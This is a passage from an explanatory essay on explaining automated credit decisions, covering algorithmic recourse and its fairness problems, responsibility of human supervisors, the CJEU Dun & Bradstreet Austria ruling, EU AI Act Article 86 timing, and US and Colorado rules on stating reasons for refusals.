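They think people need more than a way around one refusal. They borrow the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a robust good, which keeps providing a benefit when circumstances change. A good friend, for example, will help you even when it is inconvenient. Recourse should likewise be a dependable power to get bad decisions reversed, so that people can plan without constant worry. For readers who care more about dignity than consequences, they add that respecting people means treating them as capable of directing their own lives. One way to do this is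 to tell them how to get a different result.

This defence sets a standard that a single counterfactual can't meet. "Had you earned £10,000 more" would be useless as advice once our applicant turned a year older. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) finds that the recommendations of standard methods can stop working over time, even when the methods use causal models.

Advice can also become less useful when other people follow it. *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues, 2023) simulated what happens when some people follow the recommendations and the developer retrains the model on the new data. The models shifted enough that recourse would probably be impractical in some situations. In one example, a bank lends to more people who are less likely to repay. In another, a university admits more students who then fail, so it stops offering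 advice to later applicants.

One remedy is to make the organisation bear some of this risk. Barocas and colleagues discuss a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. If our bank raised its threshold to 55 while the applicant looked for a better job, it would still have to lend to her once she earned £50,000. This seems fair, because only the bank controls its threshold. It is less clear whether the bank should still have to lend to her if she turned 66 in the meantime.

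As Huang and Grote note, recourse aims to change a future decision, so it needs to be kept apart from an appeal against a past one. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest offering both in the same letter. Our applicant's letter might read:

"We would have approved you if you had no debt. If you already have no debt, please contact this office so that we can correct your file. Otherwise, you have until June to pay off your debt and apply again."

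This letter contains an ordinary recourse counterfactual, but if she owes nothing, it gives a task to the bank rather than to her. This answers part of the deflection argument. But the letter helps only with errors she can recognise, and it gives her no reason to question the age penalty.

### Who chooses what to leave out

The bank can't describe everything, so it still decides which changes to mention. Barocas and colleagues argue that this new power to choose what the applicant hears undermines one of the main purposes of explanations, which is to give decision subjects back some power. The bank's choice makes explanation hacking possible, but a bank can benefit from it without searching through thousands of counterfactuals.

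Suppose the bank lends at 12% interest to people who score 50 and at 6% to people who score 70. Given her age and debt, the applicant needs to earn £50,000 for the first loan and £60,000 for the second. If the bank mentions only £50,000, she may spend a year working towards the expensive loan without knowing that a cheaper one exists. She can't tell whether the bank chose that figure because it thought a modest goal would suit her or because lending at 12% is more profitable.

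Even the kinder motive is paternalistic, because the bank chooses her goals for her. To choose well, it would need to know about her health, her family and her plans, and collecting that information would invade her privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this the "autonomy paradox". They compare it with hiring a lawyer, which also means handing over private information and some control. But a lawyer has a duty to act in the client's interests, while lenders generally have no such duty to applicants.

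They also worry about counterfactuals that mention only the easiest changes. If a decision depended largely on race, such a counterfactual could convince the applicant that the reasons for the decision were within her control. This is close to the second step of the deflection argument. Like Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, they argue for it without testing it. Researchers could test this by giving refused applicants either advice or the main reason for the decision, then asking whom they blame and whether they intend to complain.

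### When recourse costs some people more

Complete and honest advice can still require more from some groups than from others. Take two people who each earn £30,000 and owe £20,000. Under the bank's rule, the one under 55 scores 60 − 20 = 40 and needs to earn another £5,000. The 65-year-old scores 60 − 20 − 30 = 10 and needs to earn another £20,000.

The same change can be harder for one person than for another. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano criticise a well-known method that treats debt and savings accounts as things people can change. Some Americans with large student loans may never be able to pay them down, and student debt is very difficult to get rid of through bankruptcy. An undocumented immigrant may be unable to open a savings account.

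Even small sums can be a serious obstacle. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a Federal Reserve finding that 46% of American adults could not cover an emergency expense of $400 without borrowing or selling something. Methods that assume an average level of difficulty for each change will therefore suit most people better than those in unusual or hard circumstances.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) treats unequal recourse as a fairness problem in its own right, because two groups can get equally good results from a model but unequal explanations. It also cites research that found explanations tend to be lower in quality for demographic minorities.

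This evidence makes it very likely that recourse takes more effort for some groups than for others, but it doesn't show how much more. Distances in the data can't measure that difference, because a £5,000 raise counts as the same distance for everyone. Researchers would have to follow refused applicants from different groups and record what they did, what they gave up and whether they eventually got a loan.

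### Staff who supervise a model

Organisations can also shift responsibility to their own staff. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI in three domains, found that some workers had to explain to customers decisions that an AI system had made. Other workers officially made the decisions themselves, but one of them said that the AI's recommendation was the starting point and that anyone who disagreed with it had to explain why to the team.

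*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names the risk these workers face. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects an automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails, although they had little control over it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the available readings suggested there was too much water. The operators therefore shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor's core melted. News reports concentrated on human error.

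In a documentary twenty years later, a journalist said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened. This counterfactual explanation may well be true, but the operators would probably have left the pumps on if the control room had shown the water level. The accident might not have started if managers had dealt with a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks. The journalist's counterfactual draws attention to the operators, and the other two to the plant's designers and managers.

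Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* (2022) that supervisors need reasons from the systems they supervise. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. For someone to be properly responsible for a decision based on an AI system's output, there often has to be a human who is directly responsible for that particular decision.
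2. People are responsible for a decision only if they know enough about what they are deciding.
3. The human therefore needs an explanation of the system's recommendation, and an explanation that gives reasons is especially suitable.

They concentrate on cases where the human and the system disagree. Suppose a loan officer thinks our applicant is a good risk, but the system recommends refusing her. If he sees only a score of 30, he has to guess whether the score reflects something he missed. If the explanation is that she lost 30 points for being 65, he can decide whether that is a good reason to refuse her. If the explanation is that she owes £20,000, he can check whether she does.

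But checking requires more than a reason. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) argues that supervisors should not be liable unless they have enough opportunity, experience and ability to override the system. For example, doctors who see only an AI system's interpretation of a scan can't notice when it doesn't match the scan. The loan officer would likewise need the credit records and enough time to read them.

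A sceptic could object that supervisors of very capable systems contribute too little to be responsible, whatever reasons they receive. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) supports this with a model that measures how much a human contributes to an outcome. When a system is much more capable than the human, the human almost inevitably has little causal responsibility. If our loan officer accepts 99 recommendations out of 100 and is usually wrong about the other one, he hardly affects who gets a loan.

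This objection is convincing about who causes the outcome, but less so about who is accountable for it. If the officer had the reasons, the records and the authority to overrule the system, the applicant can fairly ask why he agreed to penalise her for being 65, even if he rarely overrules it. If he had only a minute for each file, she should ask whoever set his workload.

The applicant has to know who chose the age penalty before she can question them about it, rather than the officer who signed her letter. The responsibility explanation that the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute recommend would tell her. Their checklist for it also covers outside suppliers, how long a human review will take and what the reviewer will consider.

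## What courts and statutes require to be explained

The UK guidance on explaining AI decisions is advice, but lenders in the European Union and the United States must by law explain some refusals. Judges and legislators there have required explanations of different parts of the decision.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

CK, an Austrian customer whose full name the courts kept private, wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

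The GDPR entitles people who are subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company objected that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had told her, for example, that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, a federal court ruled that the information she had received did not explain how the company had arrived at her score. But CK got nothing more, because Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already complied.

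CK challenged the council in a Vienna court, which asked an expert what information she should receive. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted the same. The expert also wanted her to see the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

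The Vienna court also saw clear signs that the information CK had received, which showed very good credit standing, did not match the profile that led to the refusal.

The Vienna court referred the case to the EU's highest court. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges confirmed that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". The ruling deals with all four options:

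| Option | What the judges decided | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. A separate right of access lets her check that the data are correct. | 61, 63 |
| Output | She has a right to an explanation of the result. She can obtain the credit profile itself through the right of access. | 57, 64 |
| Process | The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and clear enough. | 58, 59, 66 |
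| Counterfactual | For profiling like this, a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. | 62 |

The objection to formulas is that most people can't understand them. Our bank's rule is one line of arithmetic, so a letter explaining it in plain words might well be enough. The judges held that complexity is no excuse, so a bank with a more complicated model still has to explain it.

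### What a counterfactual would have to include

The judges came close to Wachter and colleagues' 2017 proposal by accepting counterfactuals. But if our bank were in Vienna, it probably couldn't satisfy the ruling with "Had you earned £10,000 more, we would have approved the loan," because that leaves out the applicant's debt and age. The judges held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, and she can hardly contest an age penalty she doesn't know about.

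A better letter would say: "We used your income, your debt and your age. We would have approved you with an income of £50,000, with no debt, or at the age of 58." This is still short and easy to understand, and it gives her something to contest and something to aim for.

The words "actually applied" matter most for CK's case. If the real profile differed from the one she had seen, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it produced the real one and why the two differed. The judges required what XAI researchers call faithfulness. A company that explains its model through a simpler surrogate therefore takes a legal risk if the surrogate leaves out something the model relied on.

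The ruling is weaker on how to verify an explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether CK was entitled to enough information to do this. The judges said she could use the right of access to check her personal data, but they gave her no separate way to test whether the company's account of its method was true. She would mostly have to rely on the data protection authority, which can demand any information it needs from a company.

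A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the judges ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right in CK's case applies to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. If a loan officer considers the score of 30 and then makes his own decision, our applicant may not be able to rely on that right.

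Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, goes further. It covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, so it can apply even when a person has the final say. It has several conditions:

- The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, known as Annex III, but not under point 2 of that list, which deals with critical infrastructure. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as the leasing industry's federation Leaseurope notes.
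- The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way.
- She must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Our applicant would therefore ask the bank, even if the bank bought its model from another company.

Under Article 86, the bank would have to explain what part the AI system played in its decision and what the decision's "main elements" were. CK's case concerned how a company used someone's data to produce a credit profile, whereas here the score is only part of what the bank has to explain. The bank should tell the applicant whether a score below 50 leads to automatic refusal, or whether an officer could have overruled the score and chose not to. The "main elements" presumably include the factors that counted most against her, although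 the article doesn't define the phrase. It doesn't mention counterfactuals either.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Under the original timetable, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, the article applied from 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The official text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main duties for high-risk systems. For systems in Annex III, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027.

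Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments neither change nor postpone it. It therefore seems to have taken effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. Broad summaries can obscure this. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the amendments as moving "the obligations for high-risk AI systems" to the later dates. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns against assuming a blanket postponement and advises companies to check the date for each obligation, although it doesn't discuss Article 86.

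However, two other provisions may leave Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to for now:

- Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.
- The amended Article 111(2) deals with high-risk systems that are already on the market or in use before the postponed rules apply. It states that "this Regulation", meaning the whole Act, applies to their operators only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date onwards.

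The second provision is the bigger obstacle. Any credit-scoring system that a bank can use today is in use before December 2027, so Article 111(2), read literally, exempts it until then and continues to exempt it unless the bank significantly redesigns it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A court might read the exemption more narrowly. SRD Rechtsanwälte describe it as an exemption from "the high-risk obligations", which might not include the right to an explanation. That reading fits better with the decision to leave Article 86 out of the postponement, but it is harder to reconcile with the words "this Regulation". Until someone settles the question, an applicant whose refusal was fully automated has a much safer claim under the GDPR.

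### Principal reasons in US credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give applicants reasons for a refusal or tell them that they can ask for reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender's statement of reasons to be specific and to include the principal reasons. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough, so our bank could not simply write, "Your score was 30, and we lend at 50 or more."

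The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes an official commentary on the regulation. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must disclose every principal reason and may cite only factors it actually considered. It must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan.

But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". US law therefore requires much less explanation of the process than the EU ruling does. It also doesn't set a number of reasons, although the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

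The commentary separates the score from the decision more clearly than much of the XAI literature does. When a lender uses a credit score, another federal law requires it to disclose the key factors that lowered the score. The CFPB states that disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy the lender's duty to explain why it refused credit. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the scoring system considered the same factors.

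### Two ways to choose the reasons

A lender that uses a scoring system also has to decide which reasons were the principal ones. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. In both, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average, which is either the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or the average for all applicants. Lenders may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

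Suppose our bank has these averages:

| Points from | Income | Debt | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 80 | −20 | −30 | 30 |
| Average near the pass mark | 80 | −24 | −4 | 52 |
| Average of all applicants | 110 | −30 | −5 | 75 |

(The rule is useful here only as arithmetic. Regulation B allows some scoring systems to consider age, but not to count it against applicants who are 62 or older, so an American bank could not lawfully use it on her.)

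The commentary allows either of two answers, depending on whom the applicant is compared with. She scored 26 points lower on age than people near the pass mark but no lower on income or debt, so under that comparison age is the only reason. Compared with all applicants, she scored 30 points lower on income and 25 lower on age, so income comes first.

Both methods are feature attributions, and the group that supplies the average is the reference population. For a rule like this one, which adds separate points for each factor, interventional SHAP would give the same differences. A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so a lender that uses one needs another way to divide the score. The commentary doesn't explain how such a lender could show that its results are "substantially similar".

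Principal reasons compare the applicant with other people, while a counterfactual compares her with the pass mark, so the two need not match. Debt isn't a principal reason under either method because she owes less than average, but the bank would have approved her if she had owed nothing. Income isn't a principal reason under the first method, although earning another £10,000 would also have been enough for approval.

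The mismatch can also go the other way. Another 65-year-old owes £20,000 but earns only £20,000, so she scores −10. Compared with people near the pass mark, her main shortfall is 40 points on income. If she raised her income to their average of £40,000, the bank would still refuse her, because her file would then be the same as our refused applicant's. "Income" is a correct principal reason, but it doesn't tell her how much more she needs to earn.

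### Which US guidance on algorithms still stands

The CFPB once applied these rules to AI more explicitly, in a 2022 circular on complex algorithms and a 2023 circular on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms. In the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*, the agency told lenders not to rely on the checklist when the sample reasons did not accurately or specifically identify their real reasons.

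The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the agency withdrew dozens of documents. In the Federal Register (2025), the agency explained that it was cutting back its enforcement and now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It added that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final".

The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, argues that the law has not changed and that the notice does not suggest any particular document was wrong (NCLC, 2025). The second point is slightly overstated, because the CFPB did criticise its own 2023 opinion on fees for account information. But it did not specifically criticise the two circulars about credit decisions, and the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the CFPB could not withdraw in this way.

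National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that in May 2026 the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03, which reminds lenders of this duty when they use machine learning. The circular it describes is so similar to the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 that the trade publication may have confused the two, but lenders have the same duty either way.

Regulation B changed in July 2026, but the three main changes listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) don't concern the statement of reasons. One of them removes provisions that supported claims of disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. An applicant who learns that a lender marked her down for her zip code will therefore find it harder to use that reason against the lender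 under federal credit law.

### Colorado and the recorded data

The principal reasons may also fail to reveal an error in the applicant's file. Suppose again that our applicant owes nothing and the £20,000 debt in her file belongs to someone else. She fell below 50 only because of this error, but neither method would list debt as a reason, so the bank's letter would give her no cause to check the debt figure.

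A Colorado law addresses this gap by requiring banks to disclose the inputs. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, banks must clearly disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. Our applicant would see the £20,000 and could ask the bank to remove it.

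The state's Department of Law has adopted rules that also count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). This could help people who already have a loan, since a wrong balance can harm them as much as a wrong debt in an application harms an applicant. But our applicant would still need the federal statement of reasons to learn that her age had counted against her.
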